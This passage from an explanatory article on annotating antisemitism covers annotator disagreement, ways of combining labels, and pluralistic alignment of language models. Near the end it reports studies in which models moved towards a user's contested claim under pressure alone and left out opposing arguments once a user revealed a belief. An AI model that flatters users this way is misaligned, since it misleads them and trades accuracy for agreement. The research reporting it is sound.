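| JDA rulebook | 70 | 30 |

The swap shows that the model mostly doesn't follow written definitions. Under the JDA rulebook it should have flagged 0, but it flagged 70, not far below the 85 it flags with no rulebook. A developer who tested only the first rulebook would report 90 per cent accuracy and wrongly conclude that the model follows the definition it is given. A customer who used the JDA rulebook would get results much closer to IHRA's.

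Some of the changes may be random, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. The developer should also swap in a reworded version of the *same* rulebook and count how many labels change. If 8 do, the 20 that changed between rival definitions are much weaker evidence that the choice of definition matters than they first seemed.

A model may also respond to what it has read about IHRA and the JDA instead of to the text of the rulebook. The developer can test for this by removing the names from the rulebooks. A stricter test also replaces the word "antisemitic" with "category K", which the rulebook defines. If the model applies the rules to category K but not to antisemitism, the word triggers its default definition. The developer can also invent a rulebook that matches nobody's definition of antisemitism, such as one that covers boycott calls but excludes Nazi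 comparisons. The model cannot have learned that definition from anyone, so it has to use the rules to get the answers right.

*You Frame It* (Soemer and Mihaljević, 2026) studies how the concept given to a model affects how it detects and reasons about antisemitism. Models' explanations for their labels also need checking. Wiedemann and Wehrend found that smaller models in particular tended to invent justifications that the post did not support, while larger and newer ones took more account of the codebook's limits. A fluent explanation that cites guideline 13 is therefore weak evidence that the model used it.

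If a model fails the swap test, the developer can have it record features, such as a Nazi comparison or a call for a boycott, instead of giving verdicts. A few lines of ordinary code then apply the chosen definition to those features. The model's default can now affect the result only through the features it reports. For example, a model that has already judged a post antisemitic may be quicker to see a Nazi comparison in it, but people agree well enough about what counts as a Nazi comparison to catch the mistake.

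## When annotators disagree

Ten people label 50 posts as antisemitic or not. They have no rulebook, so each follows a personal view, which makes this descriptive annotation. Six hold a broad definition of antisemitism and four hold a narrow one. Both definitions give the same result for 30 posts, and all ten annotators call 15 of these antisemitic and 15 harmless. The other 20 resemble statement 3, "The State of Israel is a racist endeavour". The six annotators with the broad definition call all 20 antisemitic, and the four with the narrow definition call none of them antisemitic.

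A developer training a classifier has to turn the ten answers for each post into something a model can learn from. The usual methods treat the 20 disputed posts very differently, and most of these methods give a different result if the developer recruits different annotators.

### Majority vote

The simplest method gives each post the label that most annotators chose. If *y*ⱼ is 1 when annotator *j* calls the post antisemitic and 0 otherwise, then

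label = 1 if *y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*₁₀ > 5, and 0 if the sum is below 5.

Majority voting labels all 20 disputed posts as antisemitic, and the four narrow annotators' labels have no effect on the result. If the developer had recruited four broad annotators and six narrow ones, all 20 would be labeled as not antisemitic. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) points out that majority voting implicitly assumes that annotators are equally reliable and judge independently of one another.

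Few projects can afford ten labels per post. Suppose that three of the ten annotators, chosen at random, label each post. There are 120 possible trios, and broad annotators have a majority in 80 of them. About 13 of the disputed posts will therefore get the label "antisemitic" and about 7 the label "not antisemitic", although the posts are all of the same kind and each annotator is consistent. In 24 of the trios all three people share a definition, so about 4 disputed posts will look undisputed. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) warns that two sentences with the same phrase can get opposite labels because different people saw them.

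### Dawid–Skene: one true label and ten error rates

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) deals with patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the right answer. The model assumes that each item has one true label, and that each annotator has fixed probabilities of giving each answer when the truth is "yes" and when it is "no". It also assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent given the true label.

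The algorithm estimates the model's parameters from the annotators' labels alone. It first estimates the true labels, often by majority vote, and measures how often each annotator matches those estimates. It then estimates the labels again, giving more weight to annotators who matched more often, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) describes a simpler version, the one-coin model, in which each annotator has a single accuracy *a*ⱼ. The odds that a post is antisemitic are then

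prior odds × (product of *a*ⱼ / (1 − *a*ⱼ) over everyone who said yes) × (product of (1 − *a*ⱼ) / *a*ⱼ over everyone who said no).

In the example, the narrow annotators match the majority on the 30 agreed posts and on none of the others, so their inferred accuracy is 30/50, or 0.6. The broad annotators match it every time, but real people slip, so let their accuracy be 0.9. With equal prior odds, a disputed post gets

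(0.9 / 0.1)⁶ × (0.4 / 0.6)⁴ = 531,441 × 16/81 = 104,976.

The model turns a 6–4 split into odds of 104,976 to 1, or a probability above 99.999 per cent. If the developer recruits four broad annotators and six narrow ones, the accuracies swap and the odds become 104,976 to 1 against. With five of each, both definitions fit the labels equally well, and the result depends on the algorithm's arbitrary starting guess.

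The mistake is to assume that the annotators err independently. If the four narrow annotators made independent errors 40 per cent of the time, all four would be wrong about the same post with probability 0.4⁴, or 2.6 per cent. That should happen about once in 50 posts, but here it happens 20 times. A developer can run this check on real labels, and a large excess of shared "errors" is good evidence that some annotators are following a different rule. Treating each camp as a single witness would give odds of only 9 × 2/3, or 6 to 1, in favour of the broad camp. Even those odds are too high, because the accuracies were calculated by assuming that the majority was right.

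Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, make the same objection to all models that assume a single correct answer. Such a model can rate people as unreliable just because their reasonable view differs from the answer it inferred. Tian and Zhu's alternative looks for clusters of similar answers and counts people as reliable if their answers tend to fall in large clusters. It would count the four narrow annotators as reliable, but perhaps not a lone annotator whose reasonable view nobody else in the pool shares.

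Dawid–Skene is still a good method for questions with one right answer. Whether a post compares Israel to Nazi Germany is usually such a question, so a developer who has annotators record features of each post could use Dawid–Skene to combine their answers about each feature.

### Label distributions

A developer can also keep the split. The label distribution for a disputed post is 60 per cent "antisemitic" and 40 per cent "not antisemitic", and the developer trains the model to predict those shares. If *q* is the model's predicted share for "antisemitic", a common training loss is

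loss = −[0.6 ln *q* + 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)],

which is smallest when *q* is 0.6. Training on majority labels would push *q* towards 1 instead. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that the usual effort to minimise variation assumes a ground truth exists and neglects genuine differences in how people label.

Recruitment also affects this result, but gradually. With four broad annotators the target is 40 per cent, and each further replacement moves it by 10 points. The method assumes that the annotators are a fair sample of the people whose views should count, and that there are enough of them. Ten is very few, because even if the developer had drawn them at random from some population, a 6–4 split would be compatible with a true share from about 31 to 83 per cent.

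A distribution also leaves out who disagreed. Suppose every annotator finds another set of posts confusing and labels about six in ten of them "antisemitic". The average distribution is again 60–40, but there are no camps, and a clearer guideline might remove most of the disagreement. To distinguish these posts from the disputed ones, the developer needs to know which annotator gave which label.

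### One prediction for each annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues built models that keep this information. In their most successful design, a shared language model processes the post, and a small separate output layer for each annotator predicts that person's label. Annotators don't need to label every post, because training uses whichever labels exist. For a disputed post in the example, a well-trained model returns ten predictions, six "yes" and four "no".

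A developer can still take a majority of the predictions, but can also measure how much they vary:

variance = (number of yes × number of no) / (number of annotators)².

This gives 0.24 for a disputed post, close to the maximum of 0.25, and 0 for one the annotators agree on. A platform could send every post that scores above some threshold to a human reviewer.

The researchers tested the design on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. Predicting each annotator's label and then taking the majority gave an F1 of 59.5 on the majority label, compared with 57.3 for a model trained directly on majority labels. The variance was a useful warning of errors, averaging 0.049 when the predicted majority was right and 0.170 when it was wrong.

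The design needs many labels from each annotator. On a second dataset, about emotions, many of the 82 annotators had labelled few posts, and the design beat the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. With only the 53 most active annotators, it beat the ordinary model on four, though the ranges of scores still overlapped.

A post from Gab shows a limit of scoring a model's predictions against the majority of annotators. The post mocked the idea of "a jew defending another jew". Only a few of the 18 annotators saw it, and a third of those called it hateful. The model predicted that 56 per cent of all 18 would, which counted as an error because most of those who saw the post had not. The prediction may have been wrong, but more of the 18 might have objected if they had seen the post.

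*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and predicts one label per group. This method did better than both majority labels and separate models of individuals, and it took less computation. In the ten-annotator example, it should find a group of six and a group of four without any information about definitions. A person would then have to read the posts to learn that the groups differ over Israel.

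### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, make the developer decide explicitly whose labels count. The developer specifies a jury, for example twelve seats with six women and six men. The system predicts how every annotator in the dataset would label a new post and fills the seats at random with annotators who fit. For ratings, it averages each jury's predictions, repeats this for many juries and returns the median:

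verdict = median over sampled juries of (mean of the jurors' predicted ratings).

For yes-or-no labels, each jury takes a majority vote. Suppose the developer specifies two seats for annotators who use a broad definition of antisemitism and three for those who use a narrow one. Every such jury finds the disputed posts not antisemitic, whether the original pool had six annotators who use the broad definition or four. The composition of the jury decides the outcome, and recruitment matters only if there are too few people to fill a seat. The system can also show the developer how fragile a verdict is by searching for the smallest change that would reverse it. Here, switching one seat from the narrow definition to the broad one is enough.

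Gordon and colleagues trained their model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five of 17,280 annotators. They then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times the dataset's share of non-White jurors, and they changed 14 per cent of the classifications. The choice of whose ratings to count, which most developers make without noticing, therefore had a large effect.

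Jury learning doesn't determine who should be on the jury, and the paper doesn't claim that it does. A developer who wants statement 3 removed can choose jurors who will remove it. At least the choice is written down, so other people can criticise it.

### Separating strictness from hatefulness

Item-response scaling comes from educational testing, where a candidate's mark depends on the candidate, the difficulty of the question and the severity of the examiner. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* describes how the model adds these effects together on one underlying scale. For yes-or-no labels it can be as simple as

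ln(P(yes) / P(no)) = *h*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ,

where *h*ᵢ is the hatefulness of post *i* and *s*ⱼ is the strictness of annotator *j*.

*Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning* measures hate speech on a continuous scale. Annotators answer several graded questions about a comment, and a model combines the answers into a score. The model also estimates how each annotator interprets the questions and removes that influence from the score.

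Suppose the estimates for the example are +2 for broad annotators, −2 for narrow ones and 0 for the disputed posts. A broad annotator then calls a disputed post antisemitic with probability 0.88, and a narrow one with probability 0.12. Posts that everyone condemns might be at +5 and harmless posts at −5. If the developer recruits more narrow annotators, the disputed posts stay midway between those two groups of posts, because the model attributes the extra "no" answers to the annotators' strictness. The developer still has to choose a cut-off, and choosing one near the middle of the scale means choosing a definition.

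The model assumes that annotators all rank the posts in the same order and differ only in where they draw the line, which doesn't quite fit the rival definitions. Compared with an annotator following IHRA's examples, one following the JDA is stricter about demands that Jews publicly condemn Israel but more lenient about statement 3, so no single strictness score can describe that person. Calling such differences bias is also questionable, since much of the dispute over the category is about how strict to be.

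The table compares what the methods return for one disputed post.

| Method | Six broad, four narrow | Four broad, six narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Antisemitic | Not antisemitic |
| Dawid–Skene | 104,976 to 1 for "antisemitic" | 104,976 to 1 against |
| Label distribution | 60% antisemitic | 40% antisemitic |
| One prediction per annotator | Six yes, four no | Four yes, six no |
| Jury with two broad and three narrow seats | Not antisemitic | Not antisemitic |
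| Item-response score | Midway on the scale | Midway on the scale |

### Do demographic groups explain the disagreement?

Developers rarely know which definition an annotator holds, but they often know the annotator's age, gender and nationality, and may be tempted to use these instead.

Several datasets let researchers look for differences between groups. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced a collection of conversations between people and chatbots that a large, demographically varied pool of raters judged for safety. According to *SimBench* (2025), one part has 990 conversations, 173 raters from the United States and India, and an average of 72 responses per question. Even 72 responses are few for judging a single conversation. With 36 from each country and opinion split roughly 60–40, a gap between the countries of less than about 23 points could easily be due to chance. The dataset is better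 suited to finding patterns across many conversations.

A supposedly neutral consensus can fit some groups better than others. When Gordon and colleagues trained an ordinary model on combined toxicity ratings, its average error on a scale from 0 to 4 was 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators. Modelling each annotator separately reduced these errors to 0.62 and 0.65.

Knowing annotators' groups improves predictions much less than knowing the individuals, though. Across all annotators, the ordinary model's error was 0.90. The jury model's error was 0.81 when it was given only each annotator's groups, and 0.61 when it was also told who each annotator was. Group membership alone therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement.

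In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 American annotators rate the harmfulness of the same 150 AI prompts from 0 to 100, choosing prompts that people were likely to disagree about. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits alone explained about 2 per cent of the variance in ratings. Combinations of traits raised this to about 7 per cent, and features of the prompts alone explained 27 per cent. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators tended to give lower ones.

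The 2 per cent is a share of all the variance in ratings, much of which arises because some prompts are worse than others. Annotators' traits can't explain that part, so they may explain considerably more than 2 per cent of the disagreement between annotators. They are still a weak basis for guessing how a particular person will rate a particular prompt.

GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings more accurately when it saw examples of that person's own ratings. Given their ratings of 100 prompts, its average error on 50 new ones was 19.6 points. With average ratings instead, the error was 25.4 points, barely better than the 26.3 with no examples. Part of the gain may come from learning how someone uses the scale, since some people rarely give a rating above 50. The method also requires 100 ratings per person, which is practical for a paid annotator but not for most users.

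The ten-annotator example shows why group membership is a poor proxy for a person's view. Suppose five of the ten are Jewish, and four of those five hold the broad definition, as do two of the other five. Being Jewish is correlated with holding the broad definition, but a developer who assumed that all the Jewish annotators held it and all the others held the narrow one would be wrong about three of the ten. A jury of three Jewish annotators, deciding by majority vote, would always find the disputed posts antisemitic, so the Jewish annotator who disagrees could never affect the verdict. A developer who wants to know which definition annotators hold would do better to ask them.

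Knowledge can also matter more than identity. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite research on gang-related tweets in which annotators from the communities discussed drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. A non-Jewish historian may recognise an antisemitic code that a Jewish annotator misses because they have never seen it before.

### Can language models predict disagreement?

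If a language model could predict how different people would label a post, developers could consult a varied panel without hiring one each time. The Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) competitions test this ability. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) describes the third edition, which asked 15 teams to predict either the distribution of labels or the labels of individual annotators. It covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and logical inference. The previous edition had included hate speech.

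Predicting the distribution of labels was easier than predicting individual labels. On the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators, most teams beat a baseline that always gave the most common distribution. For individual labels, a baseline that always guessed the most common answer was wrong 31.6 per cent of the time. The winning system was wrong 28.9 per cent of the time, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline.

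The top two systems overall used language models that saw examples of each annotator's earlier labels. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-placed system, which predicted each annotator's labels and then added up the predictions to get a distribution. Earlier labels greatly improved the winning system, while demographic information made almost no difference to it. One team using a smaller model did benefit from nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether a system could predict the labels of someone new.

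Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared 60 set-ups across three tasks in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* They found that models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers became worse at predicting disagreement, although simple step-by-step prompting helped models trained on human feedback. This is plausible, because training that rewards one correct answer does little to encourage a model to consider others.

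A group of models is no substitute for a group of human annotators, because the models' labels do not reproduce the range of human disagreement. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) summarises recent research as finding that models' label distributions match human disagreement only partly, and that the match varies by model. Research reviewed in *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that models tend to label too much text offensive, and that giving them varied personas does not make their answers as diverse as people's. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that any two models gave conflicting labels to 10–20 per cent of a set of safety examples, and cites earlier work finding that models disagree with one another less than people do.

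Models may still be able to identify posts that people will disagree about. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), changing the prompt was more likely to change the label given by several models, including Gemma 3 and gpt-oss 20B, when human coders had disagreed about the text. Mistral mostly showed the opposite pattern. A developer could use this instability to decide which posts need more human labels, after checking that it predicts human disagreement for the model they are using.

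*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of model that predict individual annotators, using the largest collection of suitable datasets so far. The result that matters most for disputed categories is that the models generally did better on annotators who tend to agree with others. Having more labels from a person did not significantly help. So these methods, built partly to protect minority views, tend to be least accurate for people who hold them. A model filling a jury seat reserved for a dissenter may predict a judgment too close to the majority's.

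### Signal or noise?

Researchers who keep annotators' disagreements often say that they contain useful information. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and argue that developers should preserve disagreement as an end in itself because it reflects the plurality of human values. They cite a study of two datasets in which people compared chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed on over 30 per cent of the examples, and the study attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error.

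The success of models that predict individual annotators' labels is good evidence for part of this claim, because nobody can predict random mistakes from a person's earlier labels. If knowing who the annotator is cuts the error from 0.90 to 0.61, much of the disagreement must be systematic. But some of it is carelessness, and some comes from the text. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, human coders disagreed more about longer texts, perhaps because they were more likely to miss something in them.

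A careless annotator can look much like one who holds a minority view. If an eleventh annotator in the example clicked at random, they would match the majority on about 25 of the 50 posts, and Dawid–Skene would infer an accuracy near 0.5, not far below the narrow annotators' 0.6. The two are easy to tell apart on the 30 agreed posts, where a narrow annotator gets all 30 right and the random clicker gets about 15. Developers should therefore check annotators on agreed cases and never exclude anyone for their answers to disputed ones.

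They can also show people the same post twice, weeks apart, or ask them to explain their labels. One of the LeWiDi datasets came from a project in which four annotators explained their labels and then judged whether each explanation supported its label. An annotator who marks statement 3 as antisemitic because it "denies Jews a state" has given a reason that others can assess, while one who thought it said "Jews are a racist race" has misread it.

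In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, detailed guidelines raised kappa from 0.20 to 0.78, which shows that people can follow a common rule. They can do so without coming to share a view, so the result doesn't establish that most disagreement is noise. The four narrow annotators, for example, could apply an IHRA rulebook perfectly and still think it wrong.

The word "signal" also wrongly suggests that a view deserves some influence because it is systematic. A committed antisemite may be the most consistent annotator in the pool. A model could predict this person's labels almost perfectly, but that is no reason to let them help decide what counts as antisemitism. Xu and colleagues recommend choosing annotators as carefully as a survey chooses respondents, by defining the target population and setting quotas. This is sensible, but it requires deciding whose views should count.

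### Acting on a split

Gordon and colleagues ask how a developer should act on a prediction that 60 per cent of annotators will call a comment toxic. A filter has to keep the comment or remove it, and the prediction doesn't determine which it should do.

A majority vote removes any post that more than 50 per cent of annotators call antisemitic. A developer who thinks a wrongful removal is twice as bad as a missed case would set the threshold at two-thirds, and the disputed posts would stay up. The 60 per cent measures only how many of these ten annotators call the posts antisemitic, and the developer could have changed it by hiring a different annotator.

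Xu and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from courts, which issue one binding ruling but publish the dissenting opinions. A platform could record next to its decision on a post, for example, that four of the ten annotators disagreed and that all four were using a narrower definition. The writer of the post still gets a single answer, but anyone who hears an appeal can see what the dispute was about.

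## Designing for several viewpoints at once

A chatbot, unlike a filter, can give a user more than one verdict. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to design AI systems around people's differing values instead of one averaged view. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes Overton, steerable and distributional forms. These lead to very different answers to "Is anti-Zionism antisemitic?", the general question behind statement 6 ("Zionism is a form of nationalism, and I oppose it").

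### Three forms of pluralism

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues start by separating correct answers from reasonable ones. A correct answer is one that somebody can verify conclusively, or that the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would accept. A reasonable answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. If *R* is the set of pairs (*x*, *y*) in which *y* is a reasonable answer to question *x*, then the window for *x* is

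*W*(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) ∈ *R*}.

A model *M* is Overton-pluralistic if *M*(*x*) = *W*(*x*), which means that its response contains all the reasonable answers and no unreasonable ones.

In steerable pluralism, the developer chooses a set *A* of attributes, such as values, schools of thought or populations. For any attribute *a* in *A*, the response *M*(*x*, *a*) must be consistent with *a* or follow from it. A classifier instructed to label posts by the JDA is a steerable system, and the swap test measures how well it can be steered.

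A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population *G* does:

*P*ₘ(*y* | *x*) ≈ *P*_G(*y* | *x*).

The table uses a hypothetical population in which 45 per cent say that anti-Zionism is antisemitic, 35 per cent say that it depends and 20 per cent say that it is not.

| Form | Response to "Is anti-Zionism antisemitic?" | Who it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | One answer with the main positions and their reasons: it denies Jews a right that other peoples have; it depends on the person's motive and on what they want for Jews in Israel; it is opposition to a form of nationalism | Someone who wants to understand the dispute |
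| Steerable | Under the JDA, not antisemitic on its face. Under IHRA, no example names Zionism, though a broad reader would apply the one on self-determination | An organisation that has adopted a definition |
| Distributional | "Yes" in 45 of 100 runs, "it depends" in 35 and "no" in 20 | A researcher who is piloting a survey or predicting how annotators will split |

Distributional pluralism is a poor design for a public chatbot. With these shares, two users who ask the same question get different answers about 64 per cent of the time, and neither learns that anyone disagrees. A filter built this way could delete one of two identical posts and leave the other up. Sorensen and colleagues add that such a model repeats common opinions more often, even harmful ones, unless the developer first restricts it to reasonable answers.

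Steerable systems are also inconsistent, since one forum can remove a post that another allows. This inconsistency is easier to defend, because each forum can state the definition it follows and apply it to everyone.

### Who decides which views are reasonable

The definition of a reasonable answer leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it. "Significant swaths of the population" might agree with statement 1, that Jews control the banks, in a country where that myth is popular. Sorensen and colleagues allow extra top-down restrictions, for safety and other reasons. These would exclude statement 1, but the developer would then be deciding what is reasonable.

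A popularity test can also exclude too much. Jews are about 2 per cent of Americans, so a view held by every American Jew and nobody else would fail a 5 per cent threshold. So would a view held only by Palestinian Americans, a far smaller group. A developer could reduce this problem by also admitting any view with substantial support within a group the answer affects, and then excluding claims that contradict settled evidence.

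A model will argue for only a limited range of political positions, even if its developer never thought about that range. *POW* (2025), an audit of the political positions that language models will argue for, found most of them unwilling or unable to argue for authoritarian positions of the left or right, or for views that combine right-wing economics with social liberalism. Most would argue for more extreme versions of their own left-liberal defaults. The range varies between versions, and Meta's Llama models covered more of the political space with each release, up to 50 per cent of it. Asking a model for balance on a topic such as Zionism won't help much if it can't state one side's case properly.

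The opposite worry is false balance. An answer that lists three positions side by side can suggest that they have equal support or equally good evidence. Sorensen and colleagues propose stating how much support or certainty each position has, though they note that models struggled to do so. Answers about anti-Zionism should keep support and certainty separate, because the share of people who hold a view about Jewish self-determination isn't evidence that the view is right.

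The separate class of correct answers does more to prevent false balance. The question of whether the Holocaust happened has a correct answer, so a response shouldn't present denial as another perspective. Models also make the reverse mistake and present disputed matters as settled. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* describes a test of four models on 1,139 disputed factual claims from the database Wikidata. None of the models reliably acknowledged the disputes, and letting them reason before answering hurt more than it helped.

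### Building a pluralistic system

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes one system that can produce all three forms. A large model works with a pool of smaller "community" models, each fine-tuned on text from one community. The default pool has six, trained on news and social media from the political left, centre and right. How the models work together depends on the form:

- **Overton.** Every community model comments on the question, and the large model summarises the comments in one answer.
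- **Steerable.** The large model picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and bases its answer on it.
- **Distributional.** The large model produces a separate set of answer probabilities from each comment, and the system averages them, weighting each community by its share of the population.

Suppose three communities make up 60, 30 and 10 per cent of a population, and the large model, given each community's comments on anti-Zionism, assigns "yes" a probability of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. The combined probability is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55.

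Modular Pluralism tested its system with six large models and compared it with the large model alone, with an instruction to reflect diverse values, and with a version that sent each question to a single community model. The system improved coverage of a reference list of values by an average of 68.5 per cent. The instruction alone did not help reliably and often produced stiff "on one hand, on the other" answers. Gains in steering were smaller. When ChatGPT was asked for the most common survey answer of a named American group, it was right 56.4 per cent of the time with the system and 53.1 per cent with the best alternative.

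A developer could add community models trained on Jewish, Israeli and Palestinian writing without retraining the large model, but choosing the texts would be difficult. A "Jewish community" model trained on synagogue newsletters would probably answer the question about anti-Zionism differently from one trained on a Jewish anti-Zionist magazine, and one trained on both might blur a real division. Sorensen and colleagues warn about flattening differences in this way. In the PluriHarms study, personal traits explained a small share of harm ratings, which is another reason to take the warning seriously.

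Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a single small model to give Overton-style answers without community models. Its main reward was

coverage = (reference perspectives that the answer matches) / (all reference perspectives).

Each perspective in the answer could match only one in the reference list, and a second reward penalised repetition, so the model gained little by rewording the same view. A model with 3 billion parameters had an automated coverage score of 27.2 when the researchers only instructed it to give several perspectives, and 46.7 after training. The reference perspectives came from a machine-written dataset that people reviewed, so the score measures how well the model covers that list, which may leave out views that people hold.

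Ordinary alignment training may make models less pluralistic in the distributional sense. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice surveys with people's, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical. Gemma 7B's distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 before alignment training to 0.52 after it. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* re-examined similar losses of diversity in open-ended answers and attributed most of them to alignment removing irrelevant and unhelpful material and making answers longer, so that one answer included information previously spread over several. Both findings can be true, because a long answer about anti-Zionism can present three positions, while a multiple-choice answer can select only one.

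### Measuring coverage

How much of the Overton window do models cover? Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked the people who hold the views. They recruited 1,208 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each of them three of 60 questions about politics, values and everyday life. For each question, participants wrote down their own view, rated how well the answers of eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average of at least 4 out of 5. The score for a question is

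coverage = (viewpoints covered) / (all viewpoints).

A second version weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, for an unweighted score of 0.33, and the other seven models covered none. One of the two viewpoints o4-mini covered was the majority's call for stricter laws, so its weighted score was 0.66.

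Across all 60 questions, the models' average scores ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. The score was still only 0.69 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models covered it. Even the most common view was often missing. A model that covered only the largest group's view on every question would have a weighted score of 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 had a higher weighted score.

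Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings, so that they could score new models without another survey. On the 15 political questions, the predicted ratings gave scores of 0.35 for Grok-4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro. They ranked models much as the human ratings did, but scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet too high. Later models may do better.

An answer that seems neutral may still leave out some people's views. Among the seven models that also appeared in a study of political slant, those that seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints, with a correlation of −0.41. A correlation of that size could easily be chance with only seven models, but the pattern is plausible because a bland answer, such as saying that anti-Zionism "is a complex issue", can avoid offending people without representing their views.

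The benchmark would be less useful for anti-Zionism itself. About 60 people answered each question, so a representative sample would include one or two Jews and probably no Palestinians. One question had 19 viewpoints, or about three people per viewpoint, and the unweighted score counts a viewpoint that small as much as one held by 40 people. A developer who wants to know whether an answer represents Jews who oppose Zionism, or Palestinians who accept a Jewish state, would have to recruit many more people from those groups.

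Researchers seem to have barely begun on this. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works that appeared by October 2026. Four met its criteria for measuring Overton pluralism against a defined human population, and none of the four measured it for a particular country, region or subgroup.

They also give an example of how an average can hide errors. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other think anti-Zionism is antisemitic. A model that swaps the two figures would still match the overall population, at 50 per cent, but would be wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

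A steerable system can likewise get the right results for the wrong reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) studied organisations' decisions and found that, in one domain, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how closely they followed the organisation's decision process. A model told to apply the JDA might clear statement 6 because of guideline 12 or because it clears most posts about Israel, and only harder cases would show which.

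### Users who hear their own view back

A model's coverage of viewpoints can also shrink during a conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) broke real online discussions into separate claims and found that models' answers included fewer of them once the user had revealed a belief. On the question about anti-Zionism, a Zionist and an anti-Zionist might each get an answer that leaves out the other's best arguments, even if the two answers together cover both sides.

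Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, tested how models respond when users push back without new evidence or argument. They wrote 198 short exchanges in which a user made a contested claim, read the model's reply, and then insisted on the claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73 per cent of them, and GPT-4o did so in 81 per cent of a subset of 100. Annotators judged that only 18 per cent of Claude's revisions, and 11 per cent of GPT-4o's, rested on a reason rather than on the pressure. By design, the user's claim was broadly correct in a third of the exchanges, so moving towards it was not always a mistake, but a model that changes its answer under pressure will also do so when the claim is wrong.

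Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which revisions count as principled is a value judgement. One annotator might accept a Palestinian user's family history as a good reason to revise an answer about Zionism, while another might accept only published evidence. The researchers suggest reporting scores under each of several stated standards.

Steering a model toward one definition makes it easy for users to get the answer they already believe. A user can ask for the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism (JDA), for example, because their post is not antisemitic under it. If the model answers "Under the JDA, this is not antisemitic on its face", the statement is true and the reader can see that another definition might give a different result. The reader can't see this if the model guesses the user's politics and answers only "This is not antisemitic". A developer can therefore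 let users name a definition, stop the model from inferring one from their identity or opinions, and have every verdict name the definition it uses.

### A constitution from the public

In all three forms, somebody has to choose the reasonable answers, the permitted attributes or the reference population. Gabriel's argument for fair procedures suggests involving the public in those choices, and a few projects have tried something similar. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had Americans write principles for a chatbot and then trained a model on them.

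The 1,002 participants were broadly representative of US adults by age, gender, income and region. The researchers had screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, and couldn't select by race. Participants proposed 1,127 principles and cast 38,252 votes on a website called Polis. Removing duplicates, irrelevant suggestions and offensive material left 275. To choose among them, the researchers sorted voters into opinion groups by how they had voted, which produced two groups, and calculated each statement's group-aware consensus:

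GAC(*s*) = product over groups *g* of *P*(agree | *g*, *s*).

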